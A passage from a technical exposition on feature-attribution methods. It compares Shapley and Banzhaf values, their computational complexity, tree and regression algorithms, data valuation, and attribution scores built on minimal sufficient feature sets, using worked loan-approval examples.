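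| Setting whole features in the causal graph | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| Setting single arrows in the causal graph | 3/2 | 1/2 |

If we set whole features, X₂ gets credit for an increase of 2 when it comes first, even though part of its value came from X₁. Sun and colleagues instead treat each arrow as a player. The arrows run from X₁ to X₂, from X₁ to the output, and from X₂ to the output, and an arrow into a feature must come before any arrow out of that feature. Once X₁ has affected X₂, the expected output is 3/2, so the arrow from X₂ to the output adds only 1/2. A feature's score is the total for its outgoing arrows, so X₁ scores 3/2 and X₂ scores 1/2.

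Simply requiring causes to join before effects also gives 3/2 and 1/2 in this example. The two methods differ when features matter only in combination. Suppose the bank again requires a job and a home, having a job very slightly increases the chance of owning a home, and the comparison is with an applicant who has neither. If the job must always join first, it gets almost none of the credit and the home gets nearly all of it. Setting single arrows gives about 1/3 to the job and 2/3 to the home, because the job's direct arrow can come last in one of the three permitted orders.

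Sun and colleagues prove that their method satisfies efficiency and three causal requirements, and argue that no other method has all four properties. But the scores depend heavily on the graph. Without an arrow from job to home, the two features each get 1/2. Adding that arrow, however weak its effect, changes which orders are permitted and moves the scores to about 1/3 and 2/3. Data can seldom show whether such a weak arrow exists, so two analysts with the same model and data could reasonably report different scores.

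## Computing feature scores, and Shapley against Banzhaf weights

After someone decides how to treat absent features, a computer still has to calculate the scores. The bank's rule has only eight coalitions of features, but a model with 50 features has about a quadrillion.

Computing exact feature scores for linear threshold classifiers is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any counting problem in the class #P, because it includes the problem of computing power indices in voting games. Suppose an applicant has every feature and the baseline is all zeros. As in the bank's case, explaining the classifier's decision then produces a weighted voting game, so the scores are power indices. If a lender used the rule [12; 8, 6, 5, 3, 1], scoring the last feature would mean counting the solutions to a subset-sum problem.

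The fast methods for computing voting power also work for feature scores. A lender whose scorecard uses small whole-number weights can use the table of vote totals, but that table becomes enormous when a training program fits the weights to ten decimal places.

### Which models are hard to explain

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for independent features, computing exact SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, and no harder. It is at least as hard because of efficiency, the property that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who has the scores can work out the average.

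The bank's original rule, [4; 3, 2, 1], illustrates the other half. Suppose we want the job's score for an applicant with all three features, assuming all combinations of features are equally likely. Nobody without a job gets a loan. For someone with a job, the chance of a loan is 3/4 if we know nothing else, and 1 if we know that they have a home, savings or both. Shapley's weights depend only on the size of a coalition, so we only need to add up these chances for each size, which gives 3/4, 2 and 1.

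We can find these totals without listing the coalitions. Raise the probability of having each of the other features from 1/2 to (1/2 + z)/(1 + z), and call the new average output E. Then

(1 + z)² × E = 3/4 + 2z + z².

If z = 1, for example, the probability is 3/4 and E is 15/16, so both sides equal 3.75. Three values of z give three equations, which determine the three totals. With n other features, this method uses n + 1 averages instead of 2ⁿ coalitions.

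| Model | Treatment of absent features | Exact Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear threshold rule | Baseline of zeros | #P-hard |
| Linear regression, decision trees, random forests | Independent | Polynomial time |
| Logistic regression, neural networks with sigmoid units | Independent | #P-hard |
| Any class of models that includes copying one feature | Conditional, from a simple model of correlated features | NP-hard |
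| Any class of models that includes copying any single feature | Conditional, from a dataset | #P-hard |

Logistic regression is a surprising entry, because it only adds up weighted features and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The curve makes the scores hard to compute. If the total is explained instead of the probability, the scores are easy to compute, because the total is an ordinary linear model.

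The last two rows concern the conditional version, in which absent features depend on the known ones. Van den Broeck and colleagues found that these scores are hard to compute even for a model that just returns one of its inputs. When the probabilities come from a dataset, computing the average output takes a single pass through the data, but computing the scores is #P-hard. Conditional scores therefore generally have to be approximated.

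### Why decision trees are easy

The bank lends to people with a job and a home, or a job and savings. Each condition holds for a quarter of applicants, but only three-eighths get a loan, because applicants with all three features meet both conditions. Overlaps like this make long lists of conditions hard to analyse. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) proves that computing SHAP scores for such lists is #P-hard, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee a small relative error, even if each condition involves at most two features and no feature ever counts against an applicant. It also shows that, for lists in which no feature counts against an applicant, no fast algorithm can reliably tell which of two features has the higher score. Both results about fast algorithms rest on standard assumptions in complexity theory. Random sampling can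 still limit the absolute error, so only nearly tied scores are hard to compare.

A decision tree avoids the overlaps. The bank's tree tests for a job, then for a home, and tests for savings only if there is no home. Two of its end points, or leaves, grant a loan. A quarter of applicants reach "job and home", and an eighth reach "job, no home, savings". Nobody can reach both, so the probability of a loan is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Arenas and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a wider class of logical circuits, in which alternatives never overlap and conditions joined by "and" never share a feature.

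TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and co-authors developed for models built from trees, uses this structure. For a given coalition, it sends the applicant down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it takes the applicant's own branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. If no feature appears twice on a path, the weight that reaches a leaf is a product with one factor for each feature on the path. For the applicant with all three features, the leaf "job, no home, savings" has these factors:

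| Feature | Factor if known | Factor if unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 1 | 1/2 |
| Home | 0 | 1/2 |
| Savings | 1 | 1/2 |

The job's two factors differ by 1/2. We multiply this difference by the average product of the other two factors to get this leaf's contribution to the job's score. The product is 1/4 if neither home nor savings is known, 1/2 if only savings are known, and 0 if the home is known. With Shapley's weights the average is 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the leaf contributes 1/12. The other leaf contributes 3/8, and the total is 11/24, as before.

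Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so TreeSHAP keeps a separate total for each size as it moves through the tree. It then removes each feature on a leaf's path in turn, which takes time proportional to LD² for a tree with L leaves and depth D. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues reduced this to LD in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021). Their algorithm adds the totals for all the leaves below the last split on a feature, then removes the feature once.

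Banzhaf values don't need separate totals because every coalition has the same weight. The average product therefore equals the product of the averages, which are 1/4 for the home and 3/4 for savings. The leaf contributes 1/2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/32 to the job's score and the other leaf contributes 12/32, for a total of 15/32. The algorithm keeps one number where TreeSHAP keeps up to D. It takes time proportional to L, which is the best possible because any algorithm has to read every leaf.

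TreeSHAP's way of handling unknown features matches the marginal version when features are independent. When they are correlated, it matches neither the marginal nor the conditional version. Suppose half of all applicants have a job, and three-quarters of those with a job own a home, compared with a quarter of the rest. A bank approves only applicants with both. If the tree splits on the job first, an applicant with both gets 7/16 for the job and 3/16 for the home. If it splits on the home first, the two scores swap, although the decisions are identical. The marginal and conditional versions both give 5/16 to each feature. Banzhaf and Shapley values are always the same with two features, so switching to Banzhaf weights does not remove the dependence on the order of the splits.

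### Regression and sampling for other models

For models without a convenient structure, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, turns the calculation of Shapley values into a regression. It assigns each player a number so that the sum for each coalition is as close as possible to the coalition's value, while the numbers for all players add up exactly to v(all players) − v(no players). The regression minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors, where the weight for a coalition of s players out of n is proportional to (s − 1)! (n − s − 1)!.

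In the committee, the six coalitions of one or two players all have the same weight, so the regression minimises

a² + b² + c² + (a + b − 1)² + (a + c − 1)² + (b + c)²

subject to a + b + c = 1. B and C are interchangeable, so c = b and a = 1 − 2b. The sum becomes (1 − 2b)² + 8b², which is smallest at b = 1/6. The solution is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the Shapley-Shubik index. In a large model, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions, and each run of the model helps to estimate every feature's score.

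The Banzhaf counterpart is simpler because it weights all coalitions equally, drops the condition on the total and allows a constant term. For the committee, the best fit is −1/4 + (3/4)a + (1/4)b + (1/4)c, where a, b and c are 1 for members of the coalition and 0 for the rest, and their coefficients are the Banzhaf measures. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) applies this regression to samples and proves that a number of evaluations proportional to n log n is enough to bound the error. The method was considerably more accurate than earlier estimators on eight datasets.

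A straight-line fit can also reduce the error of ordinary sampling. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, proceed as follows:

1. Evaluate the model on a random sample of coalitions.
2. Fit a simpler function f to the results.
3. Calculate the scores for f exactly.
4. Use sampling to estimate the scores for the remainder, v − f, and add them on.

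Additivity guarantees that the two sets of scores add up to the right answer. Subtracting f helps because it leaves a smaller remainder to estimate by sampling. In the committee, the average square of v is 3/8, but it falls to 1/16 after subtracting the best straight-line fit. The function f need not be a straight line. Trees often fit better, and their scores are easy to compute. To avoid bias, Witter and colleagues divide the sample into ten parts and correct each fitted function using only the part it was not fitted to.

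With 40 evaluations per feature, the tree version's average squared error for Shapley values was 11 times lower than with ordinary sampling of orders, 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP, and 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP, the best earlier method. Compared with Leverage SHAP, its error ranged from about 280 times lower on health-survey data to about 50 per cent higher on property prices. KernelSHAP did better with few evaluations. For twelve sets of weights, including Shapley's and Banzhaf's, the tree version's average error was 390 times lower than that of the best earlier method. But the models in that comparison were random forests, which are made of trees, so the comparison favoured an estimator that fits trees.

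### How often the rankings agree

Karczmarz and colleagues compared Shapley and Banzhaf scores on four datasets. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble of boosted trees, with depths of 4 to 10, and a single tree with a depth limit of 10 to 100. They then counted the average number of swaps of two features needed to turn the Shapley ranking into the Banzhaf ranking.

| Dataset | Boosted trees, top 3 | Boosted trees, top 10 | Single tree, top 3 | Single tree, top 10 |
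|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| Health survey | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 0.02 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 6.79 |
| Flight delays | 0.23 | 3.08 | 0.84 | 6.39 |

For boosted trees, choosing Shapley or Banzhaf weights hardly affects the top three features. For the deepest single trees, the two rankings agree poorly. For comparison, two random orderings of ten items are about seven swaps apart on average. Rounding errors in the Shapley scores may cause part of the disagreement.

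They also proved that the two methods agree exactly in an idealised case. All combinations of yes-or-no features must be equally likely, and changing a given feature from no to yes must never raise the output in some cases and lower it in others. The average absolute size of that feature's score over all cases is then the same for Shapley, Banzhaf or any other weights that add up to 1. If the output is also yes or no, this average is half the feature's influence. At the bank, the average is 3/8 for the job and 1/8 for the home with either weighting. For the applicant with all three features, the job's score is 5.5 times the home's with Shapley weights and 5 times with Banzhaf weights, but the ratio of the averages over all applicants is 3 in both cases. The choice of weights is therefore less of a concern when finding which features matter overall than when explaining a single decision.

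### Rounding errors

Karczmarz and colleagues preferred Banzhaf values for trees partly because they found these values much less prone to rounding errors than Shapley values. They built lopsided artificial trees in which all features but one should score zero. The errors in the Shapley values grew exponentially with depth and overwhelmed the results at a depth of about 50, while those in the Banzhaf values stayed negligible. Even with boosted trees of depth 4, different programs for computing Shapley values ranked the top ten features differently.

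Later work shows that the algorithms were at fault. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, found that two fast Shapley algorithms, including the one by Karczmarz and colleagues, rely on a step that greatly magnifies rounding errors in deep trees. Their replacement uses Owen's function, whose slope at the midpoint gives the Banzhaf value and whose average slope along the diagonal gives the Shapley value. For the bank's applicant, the slope for the job is

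(3 + 2t − t²) / 8,

where t is the probability that each other feature is known. At t = 1/2 this is 15/32. Its average from 0 to 1 is 11/24, but we don't have to integrate. The mean of the slopes at t = 0.211 and t = 0.789 is also 11/24, because a standard rule of numerical integration gives exact results for polynomials with suitably chosen points. A tree of depth D needs about D/2 points. Each slope takes time proportional to L, so the method is as fast as the algorithms it replaces, and in one comparison its error was 10¹⁵ times smaller. Banzhaf values are still cheaper, since they need only one point, but accuracy is no longer a reason to choose them.

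### Noise when the players are training examples

The best-known argument for Banzhaf weights comes from data valuation, a different game in which the players are the examples in a training set and a coalition's value is the accuracy of a model trained only on those examples. The scores can help find mislabelled examples or decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data. But training usually involves random choices, so two models trained on the same examples can differ in accuracy, which makes the value function noisy.

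In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) scored 20 photographs, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random choices made during training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.038 for Shapley values, 0.856 for Banzhaf values, and 0.001 for the simplest method, which removes one example from the full set and retrains.

They explain the difference with a quantity called the safety margin. Suppose that, for every coalition size, adding example i raises accuracy on average by at least τ more than adding example j. The safety margin is the smallest change to the value function that could reverse the ranking of some such pair. They measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the coalitions' values.

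Reversing a ranking based on removing one example takes errors in only two values, those of the full set without i and without j. Compared with the margin of that method, the Banzhaf margin is 2^(n/2 − 1) times as large, and the Shapley margin is larger by a factor of

(n − 1) / √(Σ 1/C(n − 2, k)),

where C(n − 2, k) is the number of ways to choose k players from n − 2, and k runs from 0 to n − 2.

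| Number of players | Removing one example | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |

Wang and Jia proved that no other semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value puts much of its weight on a few very small and very large coalitions, so errors in those few can reverse a ranking. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so a ranking reverses only if there are errors in many of them.

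This is a worst-case guarantee, and stable rankings are not always better. When Wang and Jia used the scores to decide how often to train on each example, the Banzhaf value gave the best or joint best accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets. When they used the scores to find mislabelled examples, the Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight datasets, worse on four and the same on one. Its average score over the 13 datasets was 0.33, slightly below the Shapley value's 0.35, although Wang and Jia describe the Banzhaf value as the best overall.

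The difference between the two weightings shows more directly in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case by a vote among the k most similar training examples. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with k = 5. Adding randomly labelled examples far from the test cases reduced the total Shapley value of the original examples by over 25 per cent but did not change their Banzhaf values. The added examples had Banzhaf values of zero.

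Suppose there are 100 training examples. The one furthest from a test case gets a vote only if it joins fewer than five others. Shapley's weights treat all coalition sizes as equally likely, so this happens 5 per cent of the time. With Banzhaf's weights the probability is below 1 in 10²³. Banzhaf values are therefore much harder to dilute with worthless data. But they are also close to zero for good examples when a test case has plenty of neighbours of the right class. Zhang and colleagues see this as a useful sign that the case needs no more data, but a seller paid by Banzhaf value would receive almost nothing for those examples.

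Zhang and colleagues also used weighted voting games to prove that the Banzhaf values are #P-hard to compute when the neighbours' votes have different weights. When the votes have equal weights, their algorithm takes time proportional to nk², so it can handle large training sets.

### How far the argument applies to features

Most of this argument does not carry over to explaining one prediction. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so with a fixed baseline there is no noise. Noise appears when someone estimates a coalition's value from a few random draws of the absent features. Taking more draws usually requires little computation, since running a model takes far less than training one. The argument applies fully only to methods that retrain the model for every coalition, such as the feature selection method of Cohen, Dror and Ruppin.

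Banzhaf's weights also have a disadvantage for features. In a model with 50 features, they put more than 99 per cent of the weight on coalitions of 15 to 34 other features, compared with 40 per cent under Shapley's weights. If the absent features' values are drawn from their marginal distribution, these coalitions produce inputs that mix large parts of unrelated cases, and a model's behaviour is least reliable on such inputs.

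Uncertainty about the model itself is a closer equivalent of training noise. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep a tree's splits fixed and ask how far the scores could move if a few more training cases of unknown class landed in its leaves. With one more case, the share of positives in a leaf that had 20 out of 60 stays between 20/61 and 21/61, while in a leaf that had one out of two it could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. Because the scores are weighted sums of the leaf values, the leaf ranges give a range for each Shapley or Banzhaf score.

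In the bank's tree, the Shapley and Banzhaf scores are about equally sensitive to this kind of uncertainty. If the value of the leaf "job, no home, savings" falls from 1 to 0.9, the home's Shapley score rises by 35 per cent and its Banzhaf value by 30 per cent. Both are this sensitive because each is a small difference between two large contributions.

### Voting among classifiers

The players can also be whole classifiers. Many systems train several classifiers and return the answer with the most votes, breaking ties at random. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) gives a coalition a value of 1 if its vote is correct, 1/2 if it ties between the right answer and one wrong one, and 0 if it is wrong or empty. This is not a simple game, because a tie has value 1/2 and adding a bad classifier can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

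Suppose two of three classifiers are right about a case. The Banzhaf value is 1/2 for each of these two and −1/4 for the third, while the Shapley values are 7/12, 7/12 and −1/6. Since classifiers that vote the same way are interchangeable, there are exact formulas for two classes. If n₋ of n classifiers are wrong, each correct one has a Banzhaf value of

(C(n, n₋) + 1) / 2ⁿ.

A correct classifier's Banzhaf value is large only when the vote is close. If 91 of 101 classifiers are right, it is below 1 in 10¹⁷, whereas each correct classifier's Shapley value is at least 1/101. Banzhaf values therefore favour classifiers that are right when the others are divided, while Shapley values also reward agreeing with a large correct majority. Someone choosing which classifiers to keep might reasonably prefer Banzhaf values, because adding a vote to a safe majority doesn't change the result.

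With ℓ > 2 classes, the Banzhaf values for each pattern of votes take time proportional to nℓ², and the Shapley values take time proportional to n³ℓ. The extra time again comes from keeping track of coalition sizes. The method handles only classifiers with equal votes.

### Ranking features without additivity

Researchers often judge a ranking of features by two tests. In the insertion test, they reveal the features to the model one at a time from the top of the ranking, and a good ranking raises the model's output quickly. In the deletion test, they reveal the features from the bottom, and a good ranking keeps the output low. Li and colleagues compared the Banzhaf value with nine related sets of weights, including Shapley's, on nine datasets. The weights that did best on insertion often did not do best on deletion.

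They also proved that additivity limits every such score. For example, the two switches for the hall light both have Shapley and Banzhaf values of zero, just as they would if the light were always off, so the scores don't show that raising exactly one switch turns it on. Any additive method reduces 2ⁿ coalition values to n scores, so many different games get identical scores.

TreeGrad-Ranker instead searches for a set of features that makes the output high when only they are known and low when only the others are known. It starts with each feature known with probability 1/2, calculates the slopes of Owen's function, adjusts the probabilities in the direction of improvement and repeats this 100 times. Each feature's score is its average slope, which after a single step equals its Banzhaf value. The method clearly beat the fixed weights on insertion and was competitive on deletion, which is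 not surprising because its objective closely resembles these tests. The results support choosing a method designed for ranking when ranking is the aim, but they do not show that its scores divide credit better.

In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a more striking example of what additivity can do. They found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible on a version of the insertion test, but becomes the worst possible when the games are added together. They propose fitting a linear function to all the coalition values, as in the Banzhaf regression, but with other measures of error. Minimizing the largest error gives scores of 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C in the committee example. Scores computed this way satisfy neither efficiency nor additivity.

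### When the scores do not add up

Giving up efficiency does no harm if people use only the ranking, for instance to drop weak features, but it matters if they use the amounts themselves. If an insurer tells a customer how much each fact added to a premium, the customer will expect the amounts to add up to the whole difference from the usual price. Efficiency also lets a program check Shapley scores by adding them up, which doesn't work for Banzhaf values.

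The discrepancy was small for the bank's applicant, but it can be much larger. With a baseline of zeros, if a decision requires all ten features, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, and together they account for only 2 per cent of the output. If it requires a majority of 101 features, the values add up to about eight times the output.

Dividing by the total makes the scores add up, but it changes comparisons between cases, just as normalising distorted comparisons between voting rules. In models, positive and negative scores can also cancel. For example, the three switches that control one light all have Banzhaf values of zero, so no rescaling can make them add up to the output of 1.

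## Feature importance as voting power over sufficient features, since 2023

A SHAP score can be large for a feature that is irrelevant to a decision and zero for one that helps determine it. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) gave the first examples in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. One of their models returns its second feature if the first is yes, and its third if the first is no. When all three are yes, the first feature scores zero, although knowing the first two guarantees the output. When the first and third are yes and the second is no, the model doesn't use the third feature, but that feature scores 1/8.

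These examples led researchers to develop another kind of score, much closer to the original voting indices. It treats a set of features as a winning coalition if those features guarantee the prediction.

### A lamp and its switch

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example in which the ranking itself is wrong. The classifier has four yes-or-no features and behaves like a warning lamp with three sensors and a switch that can disable it. When enabled, the lamp lights if exactly one sensor has tripped. Suppose the lamp is enabled but no sensor has tripped, so it is dark. The sensors fully explain this, since the lamp would be dark in either switch position.

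A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Here the only minimal sufficient set is the three sensors. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise, so the switch is irrelevant.

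To find the SHAP scores, suppose that all 16 combinations of features are equally likely.

| Sensors known not to have tripped | Chance of light, switch unknown | Chance of light, switch known | Contribution of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same weight, so the switch's score is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four scores must add up to −3/16, the output of a dark lamp minus the average output. That leaves −23/192, or about −0.12, for each sensor. The irrelevant switch therefore has the largest score in absolute value. Banzhaf weights widen this difference in absolute value, giving 27/128 for the switch and −9/128 for each sensor.

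The positive sign is a partial defence of SHAP, because learning that nobody has disabled the lamp does make light more likely. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the switch is not keeping the lamp dark and could not light it. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four features and found some where the misranked features have scores of the same sign.

| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
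|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The middle column makes the problem look more common than it is, because it counts a function if the problem occurs on even one of its 16 possible inputs. Misranking affects one case in ten, and most of those cases are due to the sign.

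### Blaming the value function

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that Shapley values were fundamentally flawed as explanations. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) instead traced the flaws to the value function, arguing that Shapley's average is sound but that the model's expected output is the wrong quantity to average.

One example uses a model with two features. The model returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, it returns 3/2 when the second is 1 and −1/2 when the second is 0. Suppose both features are 1.

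| Features known | Expected output | Chance that the output is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 5/4 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Learning the first feature always fixes the output. But it raises the expected output by 1/4 if nothing else is known and lowers it by 1/4 if the second feature is known, so the first feature's SHAP score is zero. The second feature, which is irrelevant, scores 1/4.

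The last column suggests fixing this with a different value function, the chance that the output matches the actual one. The first feature then scores 1/2 and the second zero. This version also works for classes with no natural order. *The Explanation Game* (2025) points out that an expected value has no clear meaning for such classes. If a program numbers cats, dogs and horses 0, 1 and 2, renumbering them changes the SHAP scores but not the chance of a match. Many users avoid this problem by explaining the probability of one class. In a test on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs, Létoffé and colleagues counted 43 misrankings by the standard SHAP software and none by a version that used matches.

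This repair doesn't fix the lamp example, however, because when a model outputs only 0 or 1, the chance of a match is either the expected output or 1 minus it, so the scores either stay the same or change sign. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also proposed a stricter value function, which is 1 if a set of features is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise.

### Sufficient sets as winning coalitions

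This value function defines a simple game because fixing more features never removes a guarantee, all the features together are always sufficient, and the empty set is sufficient only if the model is constant. A feature is critical in a sufficient set if leaving it free would remove the guarantee.

With the bank's rule [4; 3, 2, 1], each kind of applicant produces a different game. The scores below are Shapley-Shubik indices.

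| Applicant has | Decision | Minimal sufficient sets | Job | Home | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, home, savings | Loan | {job, home}, {job, savings} | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Job, home | Loan | {job, home} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Job | Refusal | {home, savings} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Home, savings | Refusal | {job} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Refusal | {job}, {home, savings} | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The first row repeats the committee of three. In the fourth row, the lack of a job is enough to guarantee a refusal, so the home and savings score zero, whereas they scored 1/24 each under SHAP with uniform averaging. In the last row, two sets with no features in common each guarantee the refusal. In a committee, two such winning coalitions could make conflicting decisions, but here both guarantee the same one.

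In a simple game, the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf scores are zero only for null players. A feature therefore scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this property among its requirements for a value function. The lamp's switch scores zero, and each sensor gets 1/3 on the Shapley-Shubik index. The two hall switches, whose ordinary Shapley and Banzhaf values were zero, get 1/2 each because you need to know the positions of both to be sure whether the light is on.

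The scores are never negative, so they show how much each fact helped to settle the decision, but not whether it counted for or against a loan. The applicant with nothing therefore gets the same scores as the applicant with everything.

### Three ways to count minimal sets

In 2019, researchers formally defined minimal sufficient sets as explanations, called "abductive explanations", and by 2020 some were scoring features by counting the sets that contain them. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, explain why the sets alone are unsatisfactory. In their example, a lender approves anyone who is over 20 and wants the money for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three minimal sufficient sets: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank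 balance}. Someone who sees only the first set cannot tell whether the credit score mattered. Listing every set solves this problem when there are only four features, but a larger model can have far too many sets to read.

Biradar and colleagues summarise the sets in three ways. Two come from voting theory of the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the third comes from research on causation.

- The Holler-Packel index counts the minimal sets that contain a feature.
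- The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but a set of k features counts as 1/k.
- The responsibility index is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest minimal set that contains the feature.

In the lending example, all four features get 1 on the Holler-Packel index. On the other two indices, credit score and bank balance each get 1, while age and purpose each get 1/2.

Each index is the only one that satisfies a particular list of axioms. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel lists both require that a feature not score less for belonging to additional minimal sets, that features in equivalent positions score the same, and that irrelevant features score zero. The two lists differ only in what the scores must add up to, which is the total number of memberships in minimal sets for Holler-Packel and the number of minimal sets for Deegan-Packel. These totals are as hard to justify independently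 as the total number of swings in Dubey and Shapley's axiom.

Biradar and colleagues also prove that no index can satisfy the three shared axioms and always add up to 1. If the alarm in the earlier example responds only to smoke and has detected some, {smoke} is the only minimal set, so smoke must score 1. If the alarm responds to smoke or heat and has detected both, smoke still belongs to exactly one minimal set, {smoke}, so its score cannot change. Heat must score 1 for the same reason, and the total is 2. The Shapley-Shubik index avoids this because it also depends on the sets that do not contain a feature, so smoke's index falls from 1 to 1/2 once heat can guarantee the alarm too.

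Biradar and colleagues tested the three indices on the classifiers mentioned earlier, which mislead SHAP by discriminating only in realistic cases. One of them, which used data on 6,172 defendants in Florida, decided realistic cases by race and the rest by two meaningless features.

| Method | Race ranked first or joint first |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 41.6% |
| Holler-Packel | 86.7% |
| Deegan-Packel | 86.7% |
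| Responsibility | 94.6% |

The indices do better because race determines the decision in realistic cases, so a set of features that excludes race can seldom guarantee that decision. An average is easier to manipulate, since artificial inputs can outnumber realistic ones. But responsibility also ranked each of the meaningless features first or joint first in about 61 per cent of cases, so although it detected the discrimination, it often could not separate race from the features meant to hide it.

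### When the counts mislead

Létoffé and colleagues added the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices to the list in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*. A model with seven features and the minimal sufficient sets {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7} shows most clearly why they wanted more than the first three indices. Feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction, while feature 2 always needs four others. The Holler-Packel index still ranks feature 2 higher, because feature 2 belongs to two of the sets and feature 1 to only one.

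| Index | Feature 1 | Features 2 to 5, each | Features 6 and 7, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Banzhaf measure | 61/64 | 3/64 | 1/64 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 17/21 | 3/70 | 1/105 |

Of the 64 coalitions that exclude feature 1, only three are already sufficient, those containing features 2 to 5 with 6, 7 or both. Adding feature 1 makes the other 61 sufficient, so it has 61 swings. Feature 2 has three swings, the coalitions of features 3 to 5 with 6, 7 or both. Feature 6 has one, the coalition of features 2 to 5.

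The Shapley-Shubik index gives a swing with four other features a weight of 4! × 2!/7! = 1/105, and a swing with five a weight of 5! × 1!/7! = 1/42. Feature 6 therefore gets 1/105, and feature 2 gets 1/105 + 1/105 + 1/42 = 3/70. By efficiency, the seven indices sum to 1, which leaves 17/21 for feature 1.

Létoffé and colleagues found it harder to construct a bad case for the Deegan-Packel index, but a small change to this example produces one. Suppose six interchangeable features, instead of two, can complete the long sets. Feature 2 then belongs to six sets of five and scores 6/5, more than feature 1. Its Banzhaf measure stays below 1/16 however many such features there are, because it is critical only if feature 1 is free and features 3, 4 and 5 are all fixed. Counting minimal sets raises a feature's score when many near-identical features can complete its sets. This is a serious fault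 when a dataset contains several versions of the same measurement.

The responsibility index fails in the opposite way, because a feature's score depends only on the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set containing it. In another of their examples, features 1 and 8 together are sufficient, and so is feature 2 with any two of features 3 to 7. Feature 1 scores 1/2 on responsibility and feature 2 scores 1/3, although feature 2 belongs to ten minimal sets and feature 1 to only one. Feature 2 scores higher than feature 1 on both the Banzhaf measure (39/64 to 19/64) and the Shapley-Shubik index (5/14 to 4/21).

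Another test is whether an index's scores depend on the question asked. An applicant can ask which facts guaranteed the decision, or which facts would have to change to reverse it. For the applicant with a job, a home and savings, the minimal sets that could reverse the decision are {job} and {home, savings}. These are the minimal winning coalitions of the dual game. The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices give the same scores for a game and its dual, so their scores are the same for both questions. The Holler-Packel index gives the job twice the home's score for the first question and the same score for the second. Responsibility gives the two facts the same score for the first question and the job twice the home's score for the second. Anyone using either of these last two indices must therefore choose a question, and the choice can change the ranking.

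### Sets that fall short of a guarantee

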